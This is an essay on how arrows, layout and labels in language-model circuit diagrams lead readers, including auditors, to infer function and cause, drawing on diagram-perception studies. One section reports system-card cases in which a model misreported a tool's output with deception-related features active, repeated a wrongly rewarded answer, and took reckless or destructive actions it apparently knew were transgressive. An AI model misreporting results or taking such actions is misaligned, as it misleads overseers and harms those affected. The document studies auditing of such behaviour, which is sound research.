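# How arrows and node-link layouts in circuit diagrams shape perceived causal flow

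## What a circuit diagram of a language model shows

In neural network research, a circuit is a set of parts of a network, with the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. A circuit diagram is a drawing of a circuit, usually a node-link diagram, in which lines or arrows (links, also called edges) join boxes or dots (nodes). These drawings are a main product of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

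In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Their diagram has the prompt at the bottom, the completion at the top, and boxes for the words Digital, Analytics and Group in between. Arrows run up from these to boxes labelled, for example, "say _A", where the underscore stands for any one letter, then on to "say DAG" and the output, in some cases through a box labelled "say DA_". Two other boxes, one for being inside an acronym and one for an N at the start of it, also have arrows to the output.

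A newcomer would probably read this diagram as a sequence of steps: the model picks out three words, takes the first letter of each, joins the letters and writes the result. In this reading, the word "National" plays no part, presumably because the N is already there.

Some of that is accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for one word, activity for the matching initial fell, and "say DA_" responded to changes in both Digital and Analytics. But the model writes "dag" as a single unit, not letter by letter. Each group of features also has an arrow directly to the output, which skips the later boxes. National's influence is small only in the part of the computation that the method covers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model's attention goes, which their graphs leave out.

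### What is inside the model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers say a layer "reads" when it multiplies the stream by a matrix and "writes" when it adds its result back to the stream.

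Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token before they are converted to probabilities. The topmost arrows in the acronym diagram end at the logit for "dag".

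Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply a sum:

stream = token embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

A language model's computation is hard to draw as a chain because its components all write to a shared stream. The order of the layers is the only order the architecture supplies. A head in layer 10 can use what layers 1 to 9 have added, but a head in layer 1 can't use anything from layer 10. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers have studied heavily, 144 heads write to the stream, 12 in each of 12 layers. What a head in the first layer writes is directly available to all 132 heads in later layers and stays in the stream until another component cancels it,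 so the first component to use it may be ten layers further on. Part of the token's original vector can even reach the logits without any layer changing it.

The model's design does not include a stage that finds the initials followed by a stage that assembles them. Training may well produce such stages, but whether it has done so in a given model has to be tested by experiment. Several components may instead do overlapping parts of the job at different depths.

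Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head performs two separable calculations. One determines which positions to take information from, and the other determines what to carry over from them. The acronym diagram covers the second and takes the first as given, so it can show that information moved from "Analytics" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Analytics".

A box such as "say _A" stands for a group of features, not a neuron or an attention head. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Researchers use directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

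The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that compressed artificial data through a narrow layer and then reconstructed it. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored more of them when each was rarely active. The directions for these features were no longer at right angles, which caused interference: activity in one feature looked like faint activity in others. The extension to large language models began as a hypothesis, but it is plausible because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and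 dozens of these layers share the same stream.

The crisp border around "say _A" exists only in the diagram. In the network, "say _A" is a pattern over many neurons, most of which also take part in features that appear in other boxes or are not shown at all.

### What the boxes and arrows have stood for

The first diagrams of this sort were of image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, with features as nodes and the network's own weights as edges. In practice, the nodes were mostly single neurons of InceptionV1. The circuits included a car detector that drew on detectors for wheels and windows, and curve detectors that drew on cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. Each arrow represents a grid of weights between two neurons, which one can look up in the trained network. The weights are positive where the first neuron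 excites the second and negative where it inhibits it, and they are the same for every photograph. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were already a problem for these diagrams. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one arrow covers 25 connections.

The nodes became much bigger in circuit diagrams of language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Their nodes were 26 whole attention heads, grouped into seven classes. To find the connections, they replaced what one head passes to another with what it would have passed for a sentence with different names, then measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell on average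 over many sentences. They summarized the circuit as a three-step procedure: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

That three-step summary is easy to remember and the diagram supports it, but it omits other findings in the same paper. Some heads make the correct answer less likely, and backup heads start copying the name only when the experimenters disable the regular ones. The summary also omits that the paper sets the MLP layers aside, although the model fails at the task if one disables all of them after the first.

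Attribution graphs, the type behind the acronym diagram, followed in 2025. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and its arrows show the computed direct contribution of each active feature to later features and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues obtained the features by training a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers in which only a few units are active at a time. They calculated the arrows in the replacement model, which uses the transcoder in place of those layers. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the drawing most people see has been heavily pruned, and someone has grouped similar features into boxes.

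*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, with human experts deriving the final circuit from the computed graph. Researchers are also using neurons again. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing such graphs automatically, cites a finding from the same year that circuits made of MLP neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of trained features. Grouping one graph's features into boxes by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do it for about five cents on a small graph.

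The arrow has looked much the same over these six years, but it stood first for a fixed weight, then for an experimentally measured effect averaged over many sentences, and then for a contribution calculated on one prompt in a substitute model.

### Who reads them, and for what

Most readers of these diagrams are researchers looking for ideas. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a 2025 review with contributors from five organisations, counted more than 7,000 attribution graphs that people had generated on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking inside language models. They regard a graph as a source of hypotheses that further experiments must confirm or refine. They also compare it to an execution trace, because it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but can't directly show how the model adds in general. Patel and colleagues also treat graphs as a source of hypotheses.

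Other uses rely more on the diagram. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses attribution graphs to detect when a model's written reasoning doesn't match its internal computation, and describes their edges as "causal contributions between nodes". The diagrams have also reached auditors, who use interpretability results to judge whether a model is safe or works as claimed.

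Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a pre-release test in which a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematical problem. The model reported that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Anthropic first found features connected with deception, so it asked whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. The attribution graph, printed in the card as a small schematic, shows two routes to the output. One starts from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result, and the other from an "ends in 91" feature further back in the text, where the model had already computed the answer while processing the question. Anthropic concluded that the second route had outcompeted the first, and called this a more benign explanation than an intention to deceive.

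The graph is good evidence of where the number came from. Inferring "no intent" from it requires assuming that the two routes are rival causes and that no important third one lies outside the graph. Anthropic's other evidence complicates that inference. Deception features were active just after the false report, and Anthropic concludes in the card that the model recognised the discrepancy once it had written the number.

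The same card describes a geometry problem with the answer 24, to which the model kept replying 48, the answer that training had mistakenly rewarded. Using an attribution graph, Anthropic traced this reply to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement, and took this as evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer. In June 2026 Anthropic also cited interpretability analyses as evidence that a later model, Mythos 5, was aware that certain reckless or destructive actions were transgressive while carrying them out.

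### Two readings of one arrow

For the arrow from "Analytics" to "say _A", Ameisen and colleagues computed how much the features in the first box directly add to the input of the features in the second. They did this for one prompt, in a model with substitute parts and with its attention patterns held fixed. A reader is likely to conclude something like "the model uses the word Analytics to work out that the second letter is A". That may be true, but the quantity alone doesn't establish that it holds in the original model, that one step happens before the other, as the sentence implies, or that the same is true of other acronyms, to which a reader could easily extend it. Circuit diagrams therefore raise the question of how much readers' interpretations of the arrows differ from what the arrows were computed to mean, and whether that difference leads auditors to wrong judgements.

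A circuit diagram can be read structurally, as showing what the parts are and how they connect, or functionally, as showing what happens, in what order, and what causes what.

The functional reading is reasonable. Ameisen and colleagues describe a "flow of information" from the prompt to the output, and they tested whether the original model behaves as the arrows indicate. They also warn in the paper's text that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, but someone who sees only the figure will miss this warning. Experiments with other kinds of diagram have found that arrows alone make people more likely to adopt the functional reading.

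## How readers turn arrows into function and cause

The main evidence that arrows encourage a functional reading comes from two experiments with psychology students at Stanford University. In *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, Heiser and Tversky (2006) gave each of 67 students a drawing of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system. The drawings given to 33 students had arrows marking the order in which the parts operate, and the other 34 students' drawings had no arrows. Heiser and Tversky asked the students only to describe the system in the diagram, so each student could choose whether to write about the parts or about how they work.

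Two coders, who didn't know which version a student had seen, broke the descriptions into their smallest units of meaning and sorted these into structural and functional statements. "The liquid brake fluid travels down the tube", for example, contains one of each. That the fluid is liquid is structural, and that it travels down the tube is functional. Heiser and Tversky also counted the types of verb. The averages per description were:

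| | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Functional statements | 1.26 | 2.24 |
| Structural statements | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Static expressions (forms of "to be") | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| Expressions of motion, action or cause | 1.78 | 3.26 |

Students in both groups averaged slightly under three statements each, so the arrows changed the content of the statements much more than their number. Functional statements made up about 43% of the total without arrows and 81% with them. Because students who saw no arrows still wrote so much about function, Heiser and Tversky slightly overstate the result when they conclude that diagrams without arrows elicit structural descriptions. But the shift is large for such a small change to a drawing, between 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations for each type of statement.

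The coders also tried to separate functional statements about motion from those about cause, but the division wasn't useful because people mix the two when they describe a machine, as in saying that the piston moves outward and presses on the brake shoe. The experiment therefore can't show how often an arrow led someone to claim a cause. The difference matters for circuit diagrams because "A makes B active" is a stronger claim than "A is active before B", and only someone who believes the stronger claim would expect B to change when an experimenter switches off A.

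In the second experiment, Heiser and Tversky reversed the task and had students sketch a machine from a written description. For the brake, the structural text listed the parts and their positions, while the functional text described its operation, from the fluid moving down the tube to friction slowing the wheel. Of the 93 students who read a functional text, 62 drew arrows to show how the machine operates, compared with 16 of the 103 who read a structural text. Those 16 had all rated their own mechanical ability as high, so perhaps they worked out the operation and added it to their sketches.

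Some of the test statistics printed in the paper can't be right. It reports a chi-squared value of 9 for the difference between the two groups of sketches, but the counts give about 53, and the verb comparison has more degrees of freedom than there were students. The averages and counts don't depend on these figures, so they are more reliable.

The two experiments point to a convention in which people add arrows to explain how something works, and readers assume that arrows were added for that purpose. That assumption is less safe for a full attribution graph, in which a program draws an arrow for every edge that survives pruning, whether or not the edges together explain how the model works. But readers used to manuals and textbooks have no particular reason to drop the assumption.

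### From a line to a cause

Heiser and Tversky attribute the effect to the arrow's shape. A line joins two things, so people take them to be related. An arrow is a line with different ends, so people take the relation to be asymmetric, running from tail to head as a hunter's arrow flies. The shape doesn't show whether the relation is a sequence, a path of movement, a force or a cause, so readers have to work that out from the context. An earlier paper by Tversky, Zacks and colleagues, *Lines, blobs, crosses and arrows*, made a similar proposal for a small family of simple figures, including the lines and crosses on sketch maps and the bars in graphs.

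A single arrow can have several of these senses at once. In a bicycle pump, the air goes where the piston pushes it, after the piston moves and because the piston moves, so a reader of a pump diagram can switch between reading an arrow as path, order or cause without making a mistake.

In a language model, an arrow can be accurate in one sense but not in another. A feature in layer 3 always comes before a feature in layer 9, even if the earlier feature has no effect on the later one. The earlier feature can also add to the later one's input without being necessary, because other features may add enough on their own.

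Context also helps much less in circuit diagrams than in mechanical ones. Anyone who sees a reservoir, a tube and a piston can guess that an arrow in the tube means flowing liquid. From the arrow between "Analytics" and "say _A" in the acronym diagram, a reader can correctly infer a relation and its direction, since a feature can contribute only to features in later layers. But the kind of relation depends on a definition in the paper's methods section, which nobody could guess from the two boxes. Heiser and Tversky acknowledge that in many scientific diagrams, context doesn't settle what the arrows mean.

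### When the context doesn't settle the meaning

*Arrows in Biology* (Wright, Cardenas and colleagues, 2018) reports that 632 of 1,214 figures in an introductory biology textbook contained arrows. The arrows stood for many different concepts and processes, and their style gave little clue to their meaning. The study found the same inconsistency among 230 arrows in 86 figures from a second textbook. Undergraduates interviewed about selected figures found the arrows confusing and didn't readily understand what the textbook authors had intended.

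In Wright's online survey, people saw arrows of different styles without context and had to say what each meant. Few styles had a clear meaning on their own. *Framing in Biology* (Liu, 2019), a master's thesis that repeated the survey, lists three on which Wright's respondents largely agreed: 73% took one to mean multiple steps, 65% took another to mean the inhibition of a chemical reaction, and 59% took the third to mean a concentration gradient. Textbook illustrators didn't always use the recognisable styles as students expected.

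Agreement was weaker among the 954 San Diego students who answered the same questions for Liu. The same three meanings were ranked first by 53%, 50% and 33% of them. Liu had students rank their answers instead of picking one, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the meaning students give even the clearest arrow styles depends partly on where they study. Liu also interviewed students about a diagram with both solid and dashed arrows. One reasoned that if the solid arrow meant a certain outcome, the dashed one meant an uncertain outcome, "or the other way around". The diagram had no key, so the student made one up from the contrast between the two styles. Readers of a circuit diagram whose arrows differ in thickness or colour could easily do the same if the caption doesn't define them.

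Scientists also learn to use arrows to tell stories. *Ten simple rules for designing graphical abstracts* describes arrows as a way to connect text, images and charts into "a sequential narrative". It also notes that one type of arrow can have quite different meanings. An upward arrow, for example, may mean upward movement, an increase or something good.

In machine learning, the nearest evidence concerns architecture diagrams, which show how designers arranged a network's layers, not what the network learned. *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams* reports interviews with people who read these diagrams. Unexplained symbols often frustrated nine participants, including one who complained of links the caption didn't explain, and ten commented on the lack of a standard visual language. Circuit diagrams also lack a standard, since the arrow has had three definitions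 in six years.

Students misinterpret some arrows, including very familiar ones. Textbooks usually draw the central dogma of molecular biology as DNA → RNA → protein. The first arrow stands for transcription, in which a cell builds a new RNA molecule using DNA as a template. The DNA supplies information but does not turn into RNA.

In *DNA → RNA*, Wright, Fisk and Newman (2014) asked biology students at four American institutions what happens at the arrow from DNA to RNA. About a third answered with a single technical term. Of the other 128 students, 30% described a new RNA molecule being made, but 20% said the DNA turns into RNA, and 16% described RNA as already present before transcription.

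The interviews show how students arrived at these ideas. One student, Cory, agreed that the figure was like a metabolic pathway, A → B → C, in which one chemical becomes the next. Another, Libby, described RNA coming in and attaching to the DNA, and summed up the process as "step by step by step". She had never thought about where that RNA came from and, when the interviewer asked, suggested leftover parts.

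Correct vocabulary could hide the mistake. Of the 45 students whose written answers contained one of the two misconceptions, 20 also used the word "transcribe" or "transcription". Someone who correctly says that information flows from one feature to another may likewise misunderstand what that means.

The transcription arrow is more like the arrows in a circuit diagram than the brake example is, because both concern information. A reader who interprets "Analytics" → "say _A" as a conversion will think the model uses up the word in producing the letter, but the word's contribution normally stays in the residual stream.

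Wright, Fisk and Newman suggest that students carry over the meaning arrows have in chemical reactions. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test a version of the figure without arrows, so some students may have held the mistaken belief before they saw the figure.

A study of arrows in chemistry, *Conceptual Challenges Exhibited by Naïve Undergraduate Students* (2022), has the same gap. Dorris and Rau interviewed 121 students who had just learned to read atomic orbital energy diagrams. Each arrow in these diagrams stands for one electron and points up or down to show its spin, a property that isn't a movement despite its name. Yet 78 of the students had mistaken ideas about how electrons move, and 29 of them described electrons circling the nucleus.

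In *New study identifies problems with diagrams commonly used by chemistry teachers*, a news item from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Rau says that neither textbooks nor most instructors explain what such arrows mean. However, the software that taught these students did explain it, and many of them still made mistakes. The arrows may not be the main cause, since almost all the students had taken chemistry at school, where pictures of electrons in orbit are common, and the word "spin" suggests rotation even without a diagram.

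One study compared energy pyramids, which stack the levels of a food chain, with and without arrows. Among the 18 seventh-grade pupils, those who saw arrows gave more functional interpretations, as the students with the brakes and pumps had done. But pupils who knew little about the topic had trouble with the diagram's overall meaning and misinterpreted it. The sample was very small, and an earlier quantitative study by the same researchers hadn't found the benefits they expected from arrows.

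### Talking about function and understanding it

If arrows make people talk about function, they might also help people understand it. *Diagrams and Descriptions in Acquiring Complex Systems* (Heiser and Tversky, 2002), an earlier report of the same work, describes a third experiment that tested this but doesn't appear in the 2006 paper. In it, 147 students studied a brake or a pump, either as a drawing (with or without arrows) or as a text (structural or functional). They then judged 16 statements true or false. Half of the statements were about function, for example that the pistons put pressure on the brake shoes.

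Arrows had nearly doubled the number of functional statements in people's descriptions, but they made almost no difference to the number of errors students made when tested on eight functional statements. Students averaged 1.75 errors after a drawing with arrows and 1.87 after a drawing without them, where guessing would produce 4. The average was 1.71 after a functional text and 3.0 after a structural text.

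It is likely that most students could work out how a brake operates from the plain drawing, and that the arrows mainly affected what they thought was worth writing down. This explanation doesn't fit students who rated their mechanical ability as low. They struggled to infer function from drawings, with or without arrows, and caught up only when they read a functional text. After studying a drawing, they made 3.0 errors on average, compared with 1.1 for students who rated their ability as high.

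Self-rated ability did not affect the descriptions in the first experiment. So an arrow seems to prompt a functional account about as readily from people who are poor at inferring function as from people who are good at it. A fluent account of a circuit diagram therefore may not mean that the reader has understood it.

Numbered arrows helped undergraduates understand how a toilet cistern flushes. In *Learners' eye movements during construction of mechanical kinematic representations from static diagrams*, those who saw the arrows on a two-stage diagram of the cistern answered questions more accurately than those who saw no arrows, and spent more time looking at the parts that matter to the sequence. The numbers may account for much of the benefit, since they show that the arrows stand for an order and what that order is. The experiment compared numbered arrows only with no arrows, so it can't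 separate the effect of the numbers from that of the arrows.

Explanatory drawings can also sacrifice visual fidelity. In *Visual explanations prioritize functional properties at the expense of visual fidelity*, Huey, Lu and colleagues (2023) showed 50 people short videos of machines built from gears, levers or pulleys. In each machine, half of the mechanical parts could switch on a light bulb and the other half did nothing useful. Participants drew three machines to explain how to light the bulb, and three others to help a viewer recognise the machine.

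Participants spent about as long on explanations as on depictions and used about as many strokes, so the explanations weren't just depictions with arrows added. Arrows, motion lines and other symbols accounted for 24.8% of the strokes in explanations and 1.0% in depictions, although the printed test for this difference isn't statistically significant. In explanations, participants also used a larger share of their mechanical strokes on the parts that operated the bulb, and they drew the mechanical parts larger and further from their true positions.

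Huey and colleagues then gave the drawings to new groups of viewers, who had never seen the machines. Viewers chose the right action (push, pull or rotate) 42.5% of the time with explanations and 26.1% with depictions. But they picked out the right machine from six photographs less often with explanations (65.4%) than with depictions (81.5%). The extra emphasis on the working parts didn't help them decide which part to operate, since they were right 70.2% of the time with explanations and 72.1% with depictions.

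The two kinds of drawing differed in more than their arrows, so these results are about explanatory pictures as a whole. A small published circuit diagram is such a picture, because it leaves out most of what the method computed so that people can follow the route to the output. The result about choosing a part is the most worrying for auditors, who have to decide which component to intervene on when they check a circuit. Drawings made to explain the machines were no better than plain depictions for making that kind of choice. Even the gain in choosing an action was modest, as more than half the answers were still wrong or "I don't know".

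### From brakes to neural networks

Heiser and Tversky's experiments show that arrows prompt functional readings. Their arrows were correct, and a student who read the brake diagram functionally was reading it well, so the experiments don't show that arrows produce false readings. The clearest evidence of false readings comes from the DNA and orbital diagrams, but nobody compared versions of those diagrams with and without arrows. The energy-pyramid study, which had 18 pupils, comes closest to showing both that arrows prompt a reading and that the reading is false.

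Heiser and Tversky's comparison of diagrams with and without arrows doesn't fully apply to circuit diagrams either. A drawing of a brake still shows the parts in place and touching when its arrows are removed, but a node-link diagram becomes a set of unconnected boxes. The practical alternative to arrows in a circuit diagram is plain lines, which Heiser and Tversky didn't test. Their account predicts that plain lines would suggest only that two features are related, but their data can't confirm this.

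Brakes and pumps also have parts that people know can move, which is probably one reason students wrote about function even without arrows. Features don't move, and a box labeled only "Analytics" doesn't suggest an operation. But a label like "say DAG" describes an action, so it would encourage a functional reading with no arrows. Arrows might therefore add less to how people read a circuit diagram than to how they read a brake diagram, even if the functional reading of the circuit diagram is stronger overall.

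Auditors know far more about neural networks than psychology students know about brakes, which should help them interpret the arrows. After studying a drawing, students with high mechanical ability made less than half as many errors on functional questions as students with low ability. But training doesn't always remove a misreading. Wright, Fisk and Newman found students at every level, from first-year to advanced, who thought the transcription arrow meant that DNA turns into RNA. Expertise may do even less to weaken readers' initial tendency to interpret arrows as showing function, which didn't vary with self-rated ability. No one has yet run an equivalent experiment on auditors.

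Auditors will probably read arrows as showing function, since this effect has appeared with several kinds of diagram and doesn't seem to depend on skill. There is much less evidence that they will get the function wrong, and that risk probably depends on how clearly the labels and caption specify what the arrows mean. Replacing the arrows with plain lines might not prevent a functional reading, because the boxes in a circuit diagram are already ordered from prompt to output, and readers also draw conclusions from position.

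## How position and layout suggest order and importance

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes and a set of links between them. It has no top, centre or left-hand side, so whoever draws it has to choose where to put each node. Experimenters have studied the effect of that choice by keeping the links the same, moving the nodes and asking people what they see.

### Nearness and groups

McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1996), in *Seeing Groups in Graph Layouts*, used a network of 26 bank employees with 93 links, each joining two people who often talked. Fieldwork at the bank had suggested that the staff formed two groups, each with its own subculture. Sixty-one graduate students, who had just finished a course on networks in organisations, sorted the employees into up to five groups.

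One drawing placed the employees in two clusters with only two links between them, and 45% of the students who saw it found two groups. Another drawing had three clusters with many links between them, and only 9% of the students who saw it found two groups, while 49% found three. Students also took nearly twice as long with the second drawing, averaging 133 seconds instead of 73.

In another drawing, the experimenters moved one employee, N, from one cluster to the other, where N had no links. Students predictably disagreed about which group N belonged to, but they also became less consistent about everyone else. Four employees who had looked like go-betweens in the two-cluster drawing now looked like ordinary members of their groups.

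The researchers then tried to predict how often students would put any two employees in the same group. In the two-cluster drawing, the share of students who grouped two people together fell by about a quarter with each extra step on the shortest path between them, after allowing for their distance on the page. In the three-cluster drawing, path length made almost no difference, but the share fell by nine percentage points with every 100 pixels of distance. So when the layout conflicted with the links, students mostly went by the layout, probably partly because 93 links are hard to follow by eye. In a circuit diagram with a dozen boxes, readers can check the links more easily, if they think to do so.

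Nearness also affects judgements about what a graph represents. *Influencing Network Graph Perception and Judgment* reports two studies in which people estimated probabilities from social network graphs. They used direct links and base rates, as they should, but were also influenced by the distance between nodes in the layout.

A border marks a group more explicitly. In *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams*, Saket, Simonetto and colleagues (2014) compared dots alone, dots with links, and dots with links and a region drawn around each group. People did best on questions about groups when the regions were drawn, and no worse on the other questions. This is useful when the groups are real. Circuit diagrams have a similar device, the supernode, which is a group of features that an analyst or program draws as one box. Readers will presumably assume just as readily that its contents belong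 together.

### Height, centre and direction

People tend to treat central nodes as important. In *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs* (1997), McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt showed 80 graduate students three of five arrangements of one network. The students' views of who was prominent, who connected the groups and who belonged together changed with the arrangement.

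In a later experiment, McGrath and Blythe (2004) measured how far such impressions affect practical conclusions. They gave 133 business students a case about a team of 14 auditors that had to adopt a new procedure. The students saw the team's formal organisation chart and then a network of who asks whom for advice. One version of this network placed people with higher status scores, computed from the links, nearer the top. The other placed the most prominent people in the middle.

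Each student saw both versions, believing they showed two different teams, and said which team was more likely to make the change successfully. The networks were identical apart from the names, but students called the teams the same in only 13 answers. Sixteen students chose the team with the central layout, saying it had more communication, while only two gave that reason for choosing the team with the vertical layout. Six chose the vertical team because of the key role of its formal boss, a reason nobody gave for the central one.

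The experimenters had told the students that the second team's informal structure was different, which encouraged them to find differences. The organisation chart they had just seen may also have primed them to read height as rank. But neither point explains why the students' reasons matched the layouts so closely. McGrath and Blythe describe the impression of hierarchy as an unwanted side effect of putting status on the vertical axis. They also found that the vertical layout alone didn't significantly improve students' judgments of how each person's power differed between the two charts (62% correct, against 59% with the central layout). It helped only when an animation moved each person from the first chart to the second.

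Huang, Hong and Eades (2007), in *Effects of Sociogram Drawing Conventions and Edge Crossings in Social Network Visualization*, drew the same advice network in five styles: on a circle, on concentric rings, by height, in clusters, and with no special emphasis. Their 27 participants were computer science students, six of whom did research on graph drawing. Participants tended to believe that nodes at the top or in the centre were more important and that nodes close together formed a group. The drawing style affected how well they found groups but had little effect on whom they judged important, perhaps because they could see from the 23 arrows who received the most requests for advice. Position probably matters more when readers can't judge importance by counting arrows, as in a circuit diagram, where one strong link can outweigh several weak ones.

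None of these experiments tested whether people read a row of nodes as a sequence. The best support for that idea is in *Visualizing Thought*, where Tversky (2011) argues that people give meaning to places on a page because of how they arrange things in the world. They put similar things together and line up things in the order they will need them, such as the ingredients for a recipe. A line of objects therefore comes to stand for an order in time. Tversky bases this argument on many everyday and historical examples rather than measurements, but it fits the way people lay out timelines, instructions and comic strips.

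Designers often place nodes for reasons unrelated to meaning. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Helen Purchase in which people understood a graph's structure much better when fewer links crossed, and later work in which the crossings that mattered were those on the path a person was trying to follow. Van Ham and Rogowitz (2008) describe a study of software diagrams in which people cared little about uneven line lengths but wanted related items close together. Moving a box to remove a crossing, or to put it beside a similar box, makes the diagram easier to read, but it also changes how high the box sits and what is next to it, and a reader can't tell why the designer moved it.

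### Size, colour and shape in circuit software

Circuit software adds further visual cues. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that finds circuits by any of 13 methods and can draw them as interactive graphs. A node's colour shows its component type, its size shows its importance score, and links with higher scores are more opaque. Neuronpedia (2026) uses triangles for attention nodes to distinguish them from transcoder features. In one diagram by Ameisen and colleagues, colour instead distinguishes separate paths through the model, using shades of brown.

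A reader would naturally take a large dot to mean an important part of the model, but the dot's size depends on the method that produced the score. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on GPT-2 small, using the task where the model has to complete a sentence with the name Mary. They compared each method's top 15 components with 15 attention heads that earlier research had identified. Three closely related methods found nine or ten of those heads. A fourth, called CD-T, found none, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLP layers. CD-T's circuit still did well on both of the tests they used to check whether a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour. A drawing based on CD-T's scores would have large dots in quite different places from one based on the three related methods, but it would look just as authoritative.

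The layout experiments moved nodes without changing their size or the weight of the lines, so we can't estimate from them how strongly size and opacity affect readers. In Liu's interviews, a student invented a meaning for dashed arrows, which suggests that people don't ignore such visual differences when a key is missing.

### Stories and prior beliefs

Circuit diagrams nearly always come with a prompt, labels on the boxes, and a caption that explains what the model is supposed to be doing. Two studies have examined how text affects the reading of node-link diagrams.

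In *Evaluating Effects of Background Stories on Graph Perception*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2021) showed 70 students 12 real networks. They first gave half of the students a story of about 100 words on each network, for example that a karate club had split into two camps. The stories changed which parts of the graphs people chose to look at. They also affected how well people identified communities, but not how well they found the nodes with the most links or the links that bridged two parts of a graph. This is plausible, because people can count links without knowing what they mean, but deciding where a community ends is partly a matter of judgement. Deciding which boxes in a circuit make up a "step" seems more like finding a community than counting links.

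In *Once Upon A Time In Visualization*, Choudhry, Sharma and colleagues (2020) asked online participants to work out what had caused what from one of two kinds of diagram, with or without a written narrative. One was a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The other was a Hasse diagram, in which the reader has to trace each effect back through a series of events. The researchers concluded that narratives usefully complement the diagrams for some key questions about cause. But their narratives restated the data behind the diagram, whereas the caption of a circuit diagram usually contains an analyst's interpretation. That interpretation may be wrong, and a reader who relies on it will find the error harder to spot.

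The evidence on prior beliefs comes from ordinary charts. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024), Arran Wang, David Borland and colleagues asked 92 people to rate how strongly one concept causes the other in 56 pairs, such as alcohol consumption and the severity of liver disorders. These people saw no data, and their ratings varied widely between pairs. In a second experiment, people saw the pairs in scatterplots, line charts and bar charts that showed only how closely the two quantities were associated. Their judgements of cause depended on the strength of the association, the type of chart and what they already believed about the pair.

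If this carries over to circuits, an arrow between boxes that obviously belong together, such as "Michael Jordan" and "basketball", will seem more convincing than an equally strong arrow between unrelated boxes. It may not carry over, because people may rely more on their beliefs when reading a bar chart, which has no arrows and isn't meant to show a mechanism. Bae, Cave and colleagues point out in *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science* (2024) that researchers who study how people perceive charts and diagrams have done too little work on network drawings.

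### The two layouts that auditors meet

Ameisen and colleagues present their results in two kinds of drawing. The first is the full interactive attribution graph, in which each node is one feature at one token position. Columns stand for token positions and rows for layers, with the prompt along the bottom and the output at the top. Long prompts make these graphs very wide, and Neuronpedia added sideways scrolling for them in 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

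The rows in this graph follow the order in which the layers run, and the columns follow the order of the text. Each layer processes all the token positions of a prompt together, so a node on the left isn't computed before a node to its right in the same row. Left-to-right order matches the order of computation only for text the model generates itself, one token at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. A node's row shows where its feature reads, so a feature near the bottom of the graph may have much of its effect near the top.

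The second kind of drawing is the supernode diagram, such as the one for the acronym, in which a person has arranged the boxes by hand. Beside one that shows the results of an intervention, Ameisen and colleagues warn that the position of the nodes is "not meant to correspond to token positions unless explicitly noted". They give no similar warning about height. A box can contain features from several layers and token positions, so often no single position on the page would be correct.

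The acronym diagram shows how much layout can change how the computation appears. The features for "say _A" are active at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the acronym, not at the word "Analytics". In the interactive graph they belong in the last column, with "say DA_" and "say DAG". Someone arranging the boxes by hand could put "say _A" directly above "Analytics" to make a neat column, but this would suggest that the model works out each initial at its own word. All three groups are also in layer 13 or later of an 18-layer model, so spacing them evenly up the page would make the last third of the network look like most of a long procedure.

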